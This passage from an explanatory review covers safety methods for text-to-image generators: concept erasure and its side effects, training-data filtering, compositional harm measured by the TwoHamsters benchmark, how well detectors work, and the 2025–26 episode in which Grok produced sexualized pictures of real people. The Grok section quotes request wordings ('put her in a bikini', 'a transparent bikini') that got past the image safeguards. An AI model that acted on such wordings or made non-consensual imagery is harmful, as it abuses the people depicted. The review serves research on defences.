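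The researchers' explanation is that each category pushes the noise prediction in a different direction, and some of these directions partly oppose each other. A text containing all the terms produces a compromise between them. On sexual prompts, the push from the full list kept little of the sexual category's own direction. The hate terms alone seemed to increase nudity, from 67.2 to 72.4 percent, but the difference is only 26 pictures and could be partly chance.

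Merging the lists raised the rate for violence prompts much less, from 6.2 percent with the violence terms alone to 13.6 percent with the full list. One reason may be that the full list has more terms for violence than for sexual content. A 42-term list with more sexual terms reduced the rate for sexual prompts to 25.8 percent, which fits this explanation. If so, the balance of a list matters as well as its length, and adding terms for one harm can weaken protection against another.

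The same pattern appeared with SAFREE, where the rate was 32.6 percent with the sexual terms alone and 63.0 percent with all the categories together. The pattern was weaker on Stable Diffusion 3, where the full list still cut the rate for sexual prompts from 51.0 to 18.2 percent, while the sexual terms alone cut it to 7.8 percent. The hate terms made almost no difference on that model.

These results seem to conflict with the test by Gandikota and colleagues, in which erasing 20 terms was only one percentage point worse on sexual content than erasing "nudity". That test used a different method and the milder I2P prompts. A compromise direction may be strong enough for prompts that only lean toward nudity but too weak for explicit ones.

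To avoid the conflict, *When Safety Collides* proposes choosing one category at each denoising step. The program computes a direction for every category and runs Safe Latent Diffusion with only the one at the smallest angle to the prompt's own direction. On the collection that supplied the prompts above, this reduced the overall harmful rate from 25.2 to 9.8 percent. On I2P, the rate fell from 12.7 to 10.2 percent. Pictures matched ordinary captions as well as before. Having GPT-4o sort the prompts into categories in advance worked less well, and on one of three test sets it was worse than using the full list of categories.

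Choosing a single category makes sense when a prompt contains a single harm. CALM allows up to three categories, so it can address more of the harms in a prompt that mixes several. Both methods have a broad list of categories but apply only a small part of it to any one picture.

Training can achieve something similar. The broad version of *OPSD-Erase* learns from pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, so it has many specific replacements rather than a single unsafe direction. The table shows the percentage of Stable Diffusion 1.4 pictures that Q16 marked as unsafe in each I2P category.

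| Category | Original model | Safe Latent Diffusion | SAFREE | OPSD-Erase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 21.2 | 41.1 | 7.4 | 4.7 |
| Harassment | 19.7 | 20.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Violence | 40.1 | 19.7 | 9.9 | 5.9 |
| Self-harm | 35.5 | 19.2 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Sexual content | 54.5 | 22.9 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Shocking images | 42.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 | 6.4 |
| Illegal activity | 19.4 | 20.5 | 5.4 | 3.3 |

OPSD-Erase reduced every category by at least 78 percent, so one set of weights can cover many kinds of harm. The reduction was uneven, at 99 percent for sexual content and 78 percent for hate. SAFREE's reductions varied more, from 96 percent for sexual content to 65 percent for hate.

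In the figures for Safe Latent Diffusion, hate nearly doubles while sexual content falls by more than half. This looks like a sharp conflict, but the comparison may be unreliable because some of the comparison figures follow an earlier paper's protocol and the first two columns may not come from the same setup.

On ordinary captions, the broad version of OPSD-Erase only slightly reduced how well Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures matched the text, from a score of 30.97 to 30.82. The extra coverage had a larger effect on the newer Z-Image, whose GenEval score was 59.05 after the sexual-content edit and 55.23 after the broad one. These tests excluded prompts containing the erased concepts, which is reasonable for measuring general quality but means that few test prompts would have come close to those concepts.

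### What filtering leaves behind

Removing unsafe pictures before training avoids the need to find a direction, but it too works better for some harms than for others. Friedrich and colleagues reported results by category for two versions of the same generator. One was trained on a full collection of 7.94 million pictures, 1.2 percent of them unsafe, and the other on the same collection without the unsafe pictures. The last two columns give the percentage of 10,000 test images that a classifier assigned to each category of harm.

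| Category | Share of the unsafe training pictures | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.9 | 4.54 | 2.71 |
| Sexual content | 13.7 | 3.20 | 2.39 |
| Violence | 14.3 | 5.47 | 4.98 |
| Weapons or drugs | 37.5 | 3.72 | 2.92 |
| Animal cruelty | 1.6 | 1.35 | 1.00 |
| Disasters | 0.8 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
| Hate | 3.2 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Criminal planning | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Self-harm | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

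Filtering cut nudity by 40 percent and violence by only 9 percent. Hate and self-harm rose slightly, by 12 and 5 pictures, but those increases could easily be due to chance, and there was little of either to reduce.

Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a generator must be trained on images of nudity or wounds to draw them well, whereas hate and humiliation depend on how a viewer interprets a scene. A model can draw a crowd, a sign and a frightened person without having been trained on hateful pictures. If that is right, filters are best suited to the harms that are easiest to detect automatically.

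A category's frequency in the training data was a poor guide to its effect. Weapons and drugs made up more than a third of the unsafe training pictures, but removing them lowered the unsafe rate for that category by only 0.8 percentage points. The overall unsafe rate depended on the proportion of unsafe training pictures, not their number. When the researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a collection of one million instead of eight million, the rate rose from 20.6 to 26.2 percent.

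They also tried a much stricter filter, which kept a picture only if four different classifiers all rated it safe. It discarded another 14.7 percent of the collection and lowered the unsafe rate from 16.6 to 13.6 percent. Most of the discarded pictures were probably harmless, because more than nine in ten had been flagged by only one classifier. Choosing training data therefore involves the same trade-off between coverage and selectivity. *MONET* (2026), which describes a very large open collection of captioned pictures, similarly drops any image that at least one of its detectors flags, and accepts the loss of some harmless pictures.

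Such losses don't necessarily make a generator worse. In the tests by Friedrich and colleagues, the ordinary filter had no measurable effect on image quality or on how well pictures matched their captions. But those tests used everyday captions, so they didn't measure whether the model had become worse at generating pictures of surgery or life drawings.

Further training can also undo some of the gains from filtering. The researchers trained the filtered model further on about 3,000 attractive pictures, all of which the four classifiers had classified as safe. Its unsafe rate rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent. The researchers think the extra training made the model more capable and realistic in general, including at drawing unsafe scenes.

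In a comparison of 17 openly released generators, from October 2022 to early 2026, the overall rate of unsafe images on the same test prompts rose by about 6 percentage points per year of release. The rate for nudity stayed roughly flat, while the rates for hate and self-harm rose most steeply. Friedrich and colleagues consider this consistent with companies filtering sexual material and leaving other categories largely unfiltered. Newer models also follow prompts better, which by itself would raise the rates but wouldn't explain why nudity stayed flat.

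### What stronger suppression costs

Developers can also increase coverage by suppressing a single target harder, but the model's accuracy on unrelated objects then falls quickly. Gandikota and colleagues tested a setting of ESD between the weakest and the strongest, which removed 88 percent of nudity and lowered accuracy on unrelated objects by 14 percent. Compared with the weakest setting, it removed 5 more percentage points of nudity and lowered accuracy by 7 more points. The strongest setting removed another 4 points of nudity and lowered accuracy by another 20. Removing the last traces of a concept reduces accuracy more, probably because they come from parts of the network that the model also uses for other things.

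An average over unrelated objects can hide heavier losses among concepts closely related to the target. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, built a test called EraseBench to look for these losses. It contains more than 100 concepts and covers four kinds of relationship: things that look alike, such as cats and tigers; artists with similar styles; members of the same larger group, such as goldfish and guppies; and natural pairs, such as the sun and the moon. The researchers erased one concept at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five methods. They generated ten pictures for each of more than ten prompts per concept, and used CLIP to check what the pictures showed.

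The table shows the percentage of pictures in which CLIP recognized the requested concept. A good edit results in a low percentage for the erased concept and a high percentage for related concepts.

| Method | Erased object | Similar objects | Erased artist | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 41.8 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 61.0 |
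| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 40.3 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 49.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 27.4 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 8.7 | 22.8 |

No method did well in both columns. Unified Concept Editing hardly damaged similar objects, but CLIP still detected the erased object in 42 percent of the pictures. Receler, which trains small added modules against adversarial prompts, removed the most, but after it had erased one painter, the model produced recognizable imitations of a similar painter only a third as often as before. ESD's trade-off was clearly worse than that of the three methods below it, because it removed less and did about as much damage to similar objects.

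Pictures that still showed the right thing often looked worse. After the researchers erased "cat", a model trained on human ratings scored related pictures at 72 to 75 for freedom from visible flaws, down from 88. The flaws included misplaced body parts and cropped animals. Eleven people also compared 50 pairs of pictures, made before and after an edit, of concepts that the edit should not have changed. They generally preferred the originals, even for Unified Concept Editing, the gentlest method.

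To limit this damage, Amara and colleagues added related concepts to the list of concepts to preserve. The related concepts improved, but not to their original quality, and the erased concept began to return. Erased cats gradually reappeared as the researchers added animals such as tigers and panthers to the list. Adding unrelated things, such as a house and a boat, did not help the related concepts. The model seems to use much of the same machinery to draw cats and tigers, so protecting one partly protects the other. Similarly, preserving swimwear, sculpture and anatomy while erasing nudity would probably let some nudity return.

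Using a broader concept as the anchor didn't reliably solve the problem either. When the researchers replaced Van Gogh with "Post-Impressionism" and Grumpy Cat with "Internet meme", related pictures still got worse. Bui and colleagues had better results with closely related anchors, such as replacing one spaniel with another, so a specific substitute may work better than a general label.

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that erasing an object can cause its properties to appear on something else in the picture. After cars are erased, for example, a request for a red car next to a bench might produce a red bench, and a test that only checks for a bench would count that picture as a success. With RECE, a method that calculates new weights directly, an automatic check found the property on the erased object about 24 percent of the time and on an object to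 be preserved about 57 percent of the time. The rate for preserved objects was above 50 percent for every method tested.

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary objects and painters. EraseBench includes some explicit concepts, but the main results for them combine removal and preservation into one score, so readers can't tell how much harmless content was lost.

### Statues, surgery and nursing mothers

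The harmless pictures most at risk are those that contain the target for a good reason, such as a marble nude, a breast examination or a mother nursing a baby. The usual tests tend to miss the loss of these pictures. A safety test that uses NudeNet as the detector counts an exposed breast the same way in pornography and in a leaflet on breastfeeding, so a method that spoils the leaflet's illustration gets a better safety score. A quality test with everyday captions is unlikely to include a prompt that would reveal the loss.

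*Keep It CALM* goes further than most work on suppression by testing harmless terms that border on harm. But the five areas it tests cover fighting, injury and dead animals, not harmless nudity. In one of its example pictures, the method has added clothes to a nude statue. The researchers present this as a success because the scene and composition barely changed. A museum that wanted a poster of its sculpture collection would consider the same picture a failure. Both views describe the image correctly, but they differ on whether the target should have included an unclothed statue.

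The target "shocking" creates a similar problem for medical pictures. To measure this category, the researchers had the vision-language model look for blood, severe injury, wounds and corpses, among other things, and count even weak or ambiguous signs. An accurate picture of an operation would be counted, so some of the improvement in the average unsafe rate could come from losing pictures that a nursing school would want.

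The same question to the model lists "deformity" as a sign of shocking content, so a respectful portrait of a person with a facial difference can count as unsafe because of how the person looks. A method that made such faces rarer, or made them look more typical, would appear to make the generator safer.

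## What happens when harm comes from a combination of harmless things?

Compositional harm arises from combining things that are harmless on their own. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of a child in an arcade, which can suggest underage gambling. A developer would have no reason to put "child" or "arcade" on a list of unsafe concepts, and NudeNet would not flag the picture.

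Their definition uses a judge $S$ that gives 1 to anything safe and 0 to anything unsafe. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are two concepts and $G(v_1, v_2)$ is the picture that a generator makes from both, the harm is compositional when

$$S(v_1) = 1, \qquad S(v_2) = 1, \qquad S\big(G(v_1, v_2)\big) = 0$$

The definition extends to three or more concepts, but the study mostly uses pairs because people can check them more reliably. A picture counts only if it shows both concepts, so one that shows the arcade but leaves out the child does not count.

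The researchers describe $S$ as an ideal judge that agrees with platform policies and human opinion. No such judge exists, so people have to decide which pictures are unsafe. They also have to decide what counts as a single concept, because almost any harmful picture can be split into parts small enough to be harmless.

### Why one ingredient makes a poor target

If a developer erases "child" with "adult" as the anchor, the model stops drawing children gambling, but it also stops drawing them in school photographs and family portraits. Erasing "arcade" keeps images of children but removes a legitimate place, and the model can still draw a child anywhere else that people gamble. Erasing "underage gambling" avoids both losses, but a prompt about a child in an arcade needn't contain that phrase, so an edit that depends on the prompt's wording may have no effect.

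Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, describe their work as the first to target the combination itself. To measure how much erasing a combination damages the individual concepts in it, they used harmless pairs of an object and an artistic style, such as a cat drawn as a sketch. They erased 100 such pairs from Stable Diffusion 1.5, one at a time, until the model no longer produced the pair. Then they combined each object with other styles, and each style with other objects. The table shows how often, in percent, a classifier still recognized the object or style from the erased pair.

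| Method | Object from the erased pair | Style from the erased pair |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| SalUn | 91.6 | 42.8 |
| FMN | 69.4 | 89.7 |
| ESD | 47.5 | 41.1 |
| CoGFD | 93.7 | 92.2 |

SalUn removed the pair mainly by losing the style, FMN lost more of the object, and ESD lost much of both. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports a related failure, in which existing methods don't preserve harmless things that often appear alongside the target.

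CoGFD, the method that Nie and colleagues propose, does much better. A language model first lists other combinations that express the same theme and breaks each one into its ingredients. Training then minimizes

$$L = \alpha\, e^{-D(m)} + (1 - \alpha)\, e^{\sum_i D(c_i)}$$

where $D$ is the distance between the edited and original models' noise predictions for a prompt, $m$ is the combination, the $c_i$ are its ingredients, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The loss is small when the model has moved far from its old behavior on the combination but stayed close to it on each ingredient. The distance covers only the early denoising steps, which settle the composition. With training on the first quarter of the steps, the match between pictures and prompts fell from 33.1 to 22.4 for the combinations and only from 31.4 to 29.8 for the ingredients. Training on the last quarter barely affected the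 combinations, which still scored 31.0.

In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) achieved a similar separation with 60 training steps instead of CoGFD's 150. Their method updates only the cross-attention weights that matter most for the target, reselecting them after every step. When they erased four combinations from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the match score for prompts containing those combinations fell from 31.3 to 21.1, while the score for other prompts stayed at 30.7. A developer can therefore erase a few known combinations from this older model without much damage, at least by these measures.

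Developers can also try to remove an ingredient from the training data. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, concluded that current filtering gives limited protection when a company keeps a model's weights private and none when it publishes them. They also found that filtering made the models less general.

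### Treating the relation as the target

Even the pair can be too broad a target, because a child may walk past an arcade without gambling in it. *Relationship-Aware Safety Unlearning for Multimodal LLMs* (Anilkumar, Vo and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes unsafe content as two objects joined by a relation. This approach would aim to suppress "child gambles in arcade" while preserving "child walks past arcade".

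A test of the idea on CLIP used a harmless relation, a child eating a hamburger, so that any change would come from the edit and not from earlier safety training. The similarity between reworded descriptions of this scene and matching pictures fell from 0.30 to −0.39. The similarities meant to be preserved changed by about 0.06 or less. CLIP only matches text with pictures, so the experiment doesn't establish that the same edit would work on a generator.

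Kaippilly Mana, Pawar and colleagues (2026) argue in *TIDIER* that a single score or "unsafe direction" cannot represent a relation between harmless concepts. Simple arithmetic supports a version of this claim. Suppose a filter gives every word a score and blocks a prompt when the scores add up to 1 or more. If "child" and "arcade" each score 0.5, the filter allows either word alone but blocks the pair.

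Now suppose there are two harmful pairs, A with B and C with D, while A with D and C with B are harmless. Each harmful pair needs a total of at least 1, so the four words together must score at least 2. Each harmless pair needs a total below 1, so the same four words must score less than 2. No set of scores can satisfy both conditions, so scoring words separately fails once the list contains pairs like these. This doesn't rule out every method that works with vectors, because a text encoder does more than add up words.

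TIDIER replaces the single score with a graph of 49 concepts, mostly groups of people, and 31 patterns that record hateful stereotypes as a subject, a relation and an object. When a prompt matches a pattern, TIDIER replaces the whole relation with a harmless one and keeps the person. It also checks the partly finished picture. If the picture looks more like the harmful concepts than the safe ones, TIDIER goes back several denoising steps and continues with the repaired prompt.

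The researchers tested this on 1,000 prompts, of which 400 were explicit, 400 implied harm without naming it, and 200 were harmless. On SDXL, SAFREE lowered the average toxicity score only from 0.31 to 0.30, and Safe Latent Diffusion raised it to 0.32. Both did better on Stable Diffusion 1.5. TIDIER reduced toxicity by up to 64 percent, but that figure combines explicit and implied harm. The graph covers only the patterns already in it, and people must approve every addition.

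### The TwoHamsters test

Zhang and colleagues built a test called TwoHamsters to measure how often generators produce compositional harm. They chose the name because hamsters are solitary and can fight to the death if two share a cage.

The researchers began with the content policies of OpenAI, Midjourney, Google and Meta, and with earlier test sets such as I2P. They then asked a language model to play people of different ages, faiths, races, genders and occupations and propose risky pairs, to look beyond their own cultural background. Experts then kept 51 pairs in six categories.

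| Category | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and discrimination | 14 |
| Violence and physical harm | 12 |
| Regulated goods and restricted activities | 9 |
| Societal harm and public crisis | 8 |
| Sexual exploitation and adult content | 5 |
| Harassment and defamation | 3 |

The child in the arcade belongs to the third category. Sexual content, the usual target of concept suppression, accounts for only five pairs.

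Another language model wrote roughly 100,000 prompts, some combining both concepts in a pair and others describing only one. It was instructed to make the combined prompts convey the risk through how the two concepts interact. The test therefore measures what generators do when a prompt leads toward the harmful reading, not how often that reading arises by accident.

The researchers discarded near-duplicates and made a picture from each remaining prompt with FLUX.1. They kept a prompt only if the picture matched its intended concepts better than any others in the set. Three expert annotators, all co-authors, then checked about 20,000 prompts and pictures. Their agreement was 0.73, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The finished test has 5,851 prompts that combine concepts into a harmful pair, 11,702 that contain one concept, and about 2,000 others, including harmless pairs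 and requests to edit or merge pictures.

### Safer because it can't draw both things

A generator can avoid a compositional harm by drawing both concepts in a harmless way or by failing to draw one of them. Zhang and colleagues use three rates to separate these cases. Suppose a model receives $N$ prompts that each combine a harmful pair of concepts. It draws both concepts in $A$ of the pictures, and $H$ of those $A$ pictures are unsafe.

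- The alignment rate, $a = A/N$, is the share of pictures that show both concepts.
- The conditional defense rate, $d_c = 1 - H/A$, is the share of those pictures that are safe.
- The defense rate, $d = 1 - H/N$, is the share of all prompts that don't lead to the harm.

Because $H/N$ equals $A/N$ multiplied by $H/A$, the three rates are linked:

$$d = 1 - a\,(1 - d_c)$$

For FLUX.1, the alignment rate is 99.35 percent and the conditional defense rate is 0.93 percent. The formula gives 1 − 0.9935 × 0.9907 = 0.0157, which matches the published defense rate of 1.57 percent. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same two rates are 48.59 and 14.67 percent, which give 1 − 0.4859 × 0.8533 = 0.5854, or a defense rate of 58.54 percent.

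Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a far higher defense rate than FLUX.1, but about three quarters of the gap comes from the older model's failure to follow the prompt. It drew both concepts less than half the time. If it had drawn them as often as FLUX.1 and kept its own conditional rate, its defense rate would have been only 15.2 percent. The table gives the results, in percent, for six of the ten models that accept only text.

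| Model | Both concepts drawn | Conditional defense | Defense | Harmless pairs drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.59 | 14.67 | 58.54 | 57.60 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 61.24 | 9.88 | 44.81 | 78.40 |
| SDXL | 76.78 | 6.81 | 28.45 | 89.80 |
| Janus-Pro | 74.00 | 6.52 | 30.83 | 17.80 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93.43 | 3.09 | 9.45 | 96.60 |
| FLUX.1 | 99.35 | 0.93 | 1.57 | 99.40 |

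As models get better at drawing both concepts, their defense rates generally fall. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which audited 11 generators for pictures such as forged records, likewise associates stronger generation ability with greater harm. Janus-Pro, oddly, drew 74 percent of the harmful pairs but only 17.8 percent of the harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect the harmless pairs were rare in its training data.

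A weak model may draw a child and an arcade game side by side without connecting them, and the picture would count as a successful defense. So even the conditional rate of 14.67 percent doesn't show that Stable Diffusion 1.4 can recognize harm.

The study also covered three systems that accept pictures as well as text: GPT-image-2, Qwen-Image and Step1x. With text alone, their conditional rates were 4.2 to 7.5 percent. For requests to add one concept to a picture of the other, the rates rose to 26.9 to 29.9 percent. GPT-image-2 had a defense rate of 69.89 percent on these editing requests, but mainly because it showed both concepts in only 41.19 percent of results.

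Another limitation of the conditional rate is that a refusal, which produces no picture, would presumably lower the alignment rate and look like a failure to draw. With text alone, GPT-image-2 drew both concepts for 87.75 percent of the harmful pairs and 98.19 percent of the harmless ones, and refusals could explain part of that difference. But the difference was even larger for Qwen-Image, which the researchers ran on their own computers, so harmful pairs may simply be harder to draw.

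### Erasing ten pairs from SDXL

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether concept suppression could stop SDXL from producing compositional harm. They tried nine methods on the ten pairs with the most prompts. The table shows the average results, in percent, for the unedited model and five of the methods.

| Method | Both concepts drawn | Conditional defense | Defense | Harmless pairs drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
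| Unedited SDXL | 81.28 | 6.22 | 22.75 | 89.80 |
| Negative prompt | 71.44 | 9.82 | 34.12 | 83.60 |
| CoGFD | 69.64 | 11.78 | 37.57 | 89.62 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 65.67 | 10.76 | 38.60 | 89.06 |
| ESD | 66.85 | 14.89 | 39.87 | 88.60 |
| KSCU | 61.00 | 13.13 | 44.62 | 88.24 |

KSCU, which several of the same researchers developed, raised the defense rate most, from 22.75 to 44.62 percent, but more than half of the prompts still led to the harm. No method had a conditional rate above 14.89 percent, so when an edited model drew both concepts, the picture was unsafe at least 85 percent of the time.

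Most of KSCU's gain came from drawing the pair less often. If its alignment rate had fallen to 61 percent while the conditional rate stayed at 6.22, the formula would give a defense rate of about 43 percent, close to the published 44.62. (The formula is only approximate here because the published figures are averages over ten pairs.)

The researchers call the trade-off between safety and usefulness severe, but their usefulness results are mixed. KSCU hardly affected harmless pairs, and the share of single concepts that the model could draw fell from 95.93 to 91.32 percent. The drop was larger on prompts for pairs that the edit hadn't targeted, from 88.52 to 71.41 percent. The true loss on those prompts may be smaller, because the 88.52 percent is hard to reconcile with the 76.78 percent that unedited SDXL scored across all the harmful pairs.

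CoGFD's modest result also contrasts with its success in the tests by Nie and colleagues, who used Stable Diffusion 1.5. Zhang and colleagues applied every method to SDXL with its default settings, although most of the methods had been developed for older models. Some might do better with different settings. The test covers too few pairs to show that erasing combinations can't work, but it does show that success on Stable Diffusion 1.5 doesn't automatically carry over to SDXL.

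### What the detectors found

If the generator draws the harmful combination, a detector might still catch it. Zhang and colleagues tested eight detectors on a set with about ten harmful pictures for every safe one. The filter that comes with Stable Diffusion, which checks only for sexual content, found none of the harmful pictures. Q16 found 52.93 percent of them, and LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language model trained for safety checks, found 46.86 percent.

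A classifier that reads only the prompt did better, finding 83.07 percent, but it also raised many false alarms. The published accuracy figures imply that 7.88 percent of the test items were safe. The text classifier was right about 81.62 percent of all items. If $x$ is the share of safe items that it let through, then

$$0.8307 \times 0.9212 + x \times 0.0788 = 0.8162$$

which gives $x \approx 0.65$. The classifier therefore flagged about 35 percent of the safe items. In a service where 1 prompt in 100 was harmful, that would mean about 42 false alarms for every correct one, if the harmless prompts resembled those in the test. Combining the classifier with Q16 raised the share of harmful items found to 92.10 percent, with about the same rate of false alarms.

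Training detectors on examples helps, though less with combinations they haven't seen. Before such training, an image detector called MultiHeaded found 21.46 percent of the harmful pictures. After training on half of the TwoHamsters samples, it found 90.56 percent in the other half, which contained the same pairs. When the researchers instead held back half of the pairs from training, it found 68.26 percent. The published scores for that test imply that about half of the pictures it flagged were harmless.

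The researchers looked inside the models for an explanation. FLUX.1's attention maps showed where it had placed each concept but no sign of a separate response to the harmful meaning. In CLIP's vector space, pictures of the combination lay near or between pictures of the ingredients instead of forming an unsafe group. But the classifier they built to score the generators uses vectors from the same type of image encoder, so such vectors must contain enough information to recognize at least the familiar pairs.

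A similar problem arises when pictures are harmless individually but harmful as a set. Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, tested detectors on 287 harmful sets and 287 safe ones. OpenAI's moderation service, which received each set as one combined image, flagged 16 percent of the harmful sets. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 94 percent of them, but also about a third of the safe sets. A smaller model that the researchers trained for the task flagged 92 percent of the harmful sets and about 10 percent of the safe ones. People had to check the labels in the collection because the three language models used as judges often disagreed.

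### Who decides that a pair is harmful?

The TwoHamsters results depend on a classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on TwoHamsters itself. One part judges safety, and two others recognize the concepts. Its safety scores had a correlation of 0.83 with ratings from three experts on 500 pictures from the test, but 0.49 on 500 pictures from the collection by Nie and colleagues, which contained unfamiliar combinations.

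The classifier may also have learned a shortcut from its training examples. In TwoHamsters, the unsafe prompts combine a listed pair of concepts and the safe prompts contain only one, so a classifier could score well by marking any picture with both concepts as unsafe. It would then count a picture of a child walking past an arcade with her parents as a failure, and every model that drew both concepts would have a conditional defense rate near zero. The alignment rates depend on the easier task of recognizing the concepts, which the classifier did with over 98 percent accuracy. The evidence that older models often fail to draw both concepts is therefore stronger than the evidence about how many of the completed pictures are harmful.

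FLUX.1's figures are extreme partly because of how the researchers selected the prompts. They kept only those for which FLUX.1 had drawn the right concepts and annotators had accepted the picture as harmful, so the model was almost bound to do the same in the test. The general pattern doesn't depend on FLUX.1, though, because Stable Diffusion 3.5 played no part in the selection and still drew both concepts in 93.43 percent of the pictures, with a conditional defense rate of 3.09 percent.

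The choice of pairs is harder to check. The researchers picked the pairs and did the annotation themselves. As a second check, they asked LLaVA-Guard to assess the harmful pictures, but they first told it which harm each picture might convey and which group it might target. In the detector test, which gave no such hints, LLaVA-Guard recognized fewer than half of the harmful pictures. It may have lacked the cultural knowledge to see the harm, or the harm may not be apparent until someone points it out.

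People could disagree about whether some of the pairs are harmful. A parent might see a child in an arcade as an ordinary day out, since many arcades offer racing games and claw machines. The societal harm category includes disasters, which newspapers and films regularly depict. Several pairs in the hate category combine a group of people with an everyday object that features in a stereotype. A viewer who knows the stereotype may find the picture insulting, while another sees a person with an object. Blocking every such picture would also prevent members of that group from appearing in ordinary scenes. A few pairs involve named public figures, whose consent also matters.

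These associations also change over time, because a news event or an online joke can quickly give a harmless pair a hostile meaning. Zhang and colleagues present their 51 pairs as a baseline, not a complete list.

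## When does harm depend on who is shown and whether they agreed?

A painter might use a generator to make a realistic nude of a woman who doesn't exist. The picture exposes nobody and may be lawful art. Someone else might upload a photograph of a colleague and have a generator put her in a bikini and a sexual pose. That picture may be abuse, even though her breasts and genitals are covered. A method that suppresses nudity blocks the first picture but can let the second through.

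Consent can matter even when two pictures are identical. Suppose a woman has a generator make a nude portrait of her from her own photograph, and a former partner makes the same picture without asking her. A detector that examines only the picture gives both the same score, so a rule based on that score must block both or allow both. If she had agreed to 30 of every 100 such pictures, the rule would get at least 30 wrong, because it would block all 100 or allow all 100. A better detector wouldn't help, because the picture doesn't show whether she agreed.

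Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual or undressed images of a real person made or shared without that person's agreement. In the winter of 2025–26, users of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualized pictures of real people, and outsiders could measure how many.

### What people asked Grok for

xAI's Grok has a public account on X, a social network in the same corporate group. Users could reply to someone's photo, mention the account and ask for a changed version, which the account then posted publicly. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), xAI introduced a "spicy mode" for adult content on Grok's own website in August 2025. During December, more and more users asked the X account to undress people in photos, with requests such as "put her in a bikini".

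That request contains no name and no word for nudity. The photo determines who "her" is, so a text encoder given only these words would produce the same vectors for any woman, whether or not she had agreed. Users didn't need jailbreaks, because simple requests worked.

On December 31, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many. According to Fortune (2026), users could still get results on January 6 by asking for "a transparent bikini".

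### What the estimates counted

Three groups estimated how many of the pictures were sexualized. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, collected 50,000 requests and 20,000 images without selecting for any kind of content. Conger and colleagues at *The New York Times* used one AI model to find pictures containing women and another to judge whether those pictures were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate examined a random sample.

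| Estimate by | Period | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | December 25 to January 1 | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | January 1 to 7 | 525,000 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | 20,000 | Sexualized images of men, women or children | About 65% |

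Multiplying the total number of images posted by the newspaper's share gives 1.8 million pictures, and using the Center's share gives just over three million. The Center's figure is higher partly because it includes men and children. The Center also counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, in a sexual position, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

AI Forensics reports that 81 percent of the people in minimal attire were women. Women in minimal attire therefore appeared in about 43 percent of its sample (0.53 × 0.81), close to the newspaper's 41 percent. The two groups sampled different days and applied different criteria, so the match may be partly coincidence, but it makes the lower estimate more credible.

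The figures for children differ more. In the AI Forensics sample, 2 percent of the images showed someone who appeared to be under 18, whatever the person was wearing. The Center found 101 sexualized images of children, or 0.5 percent of its sample, and extrapolated to more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18,500 to 27,500, and judging age from appearance adds more uncertainty. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That wording treats the estimate as a minimum and assumes that every image meets the legal definition, although the Center's criteria include swimwear.

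None of these groups measured consent, so Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would count as minimal attire even though he chose to share it. The evidence about consent is indirect but substantial. AI Forensics found that 95 percent of the posts mentioning Grok's account were replies to other people's posts. Conger and colleagues found pictures of influencers, musicians and actresses, and of people who seemed to be everyday users. One woman replied to a sexualized picture of herself, "I didn't give you my permission".

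### The rule X announced in January

X first limited image generation to paying users, on January 8. This greatly reduced the number of images, but AI Forensics objected that the company was charging for the capability instead of removing it.

On January 14, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The change applied to paying users too (Bloomberg Law, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026). The German broadcaster DW reported that X also began blocking some image requests based on the user's location.

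Unlike a nudity target, the new rule covered partly clothed people and applied only to real people. It didn't mention consent, so a woman who wanted to see herself in a bikini would get the same refusal as a stranger who had copied her photo.

In practice, the restriction seemed to depend on the garment requested. Conger and colleagues found that the account now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits, which women who hadn't agreed to be shown in a bikini presumably hadn't agreed to either. The restriction also didn't extend to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private.

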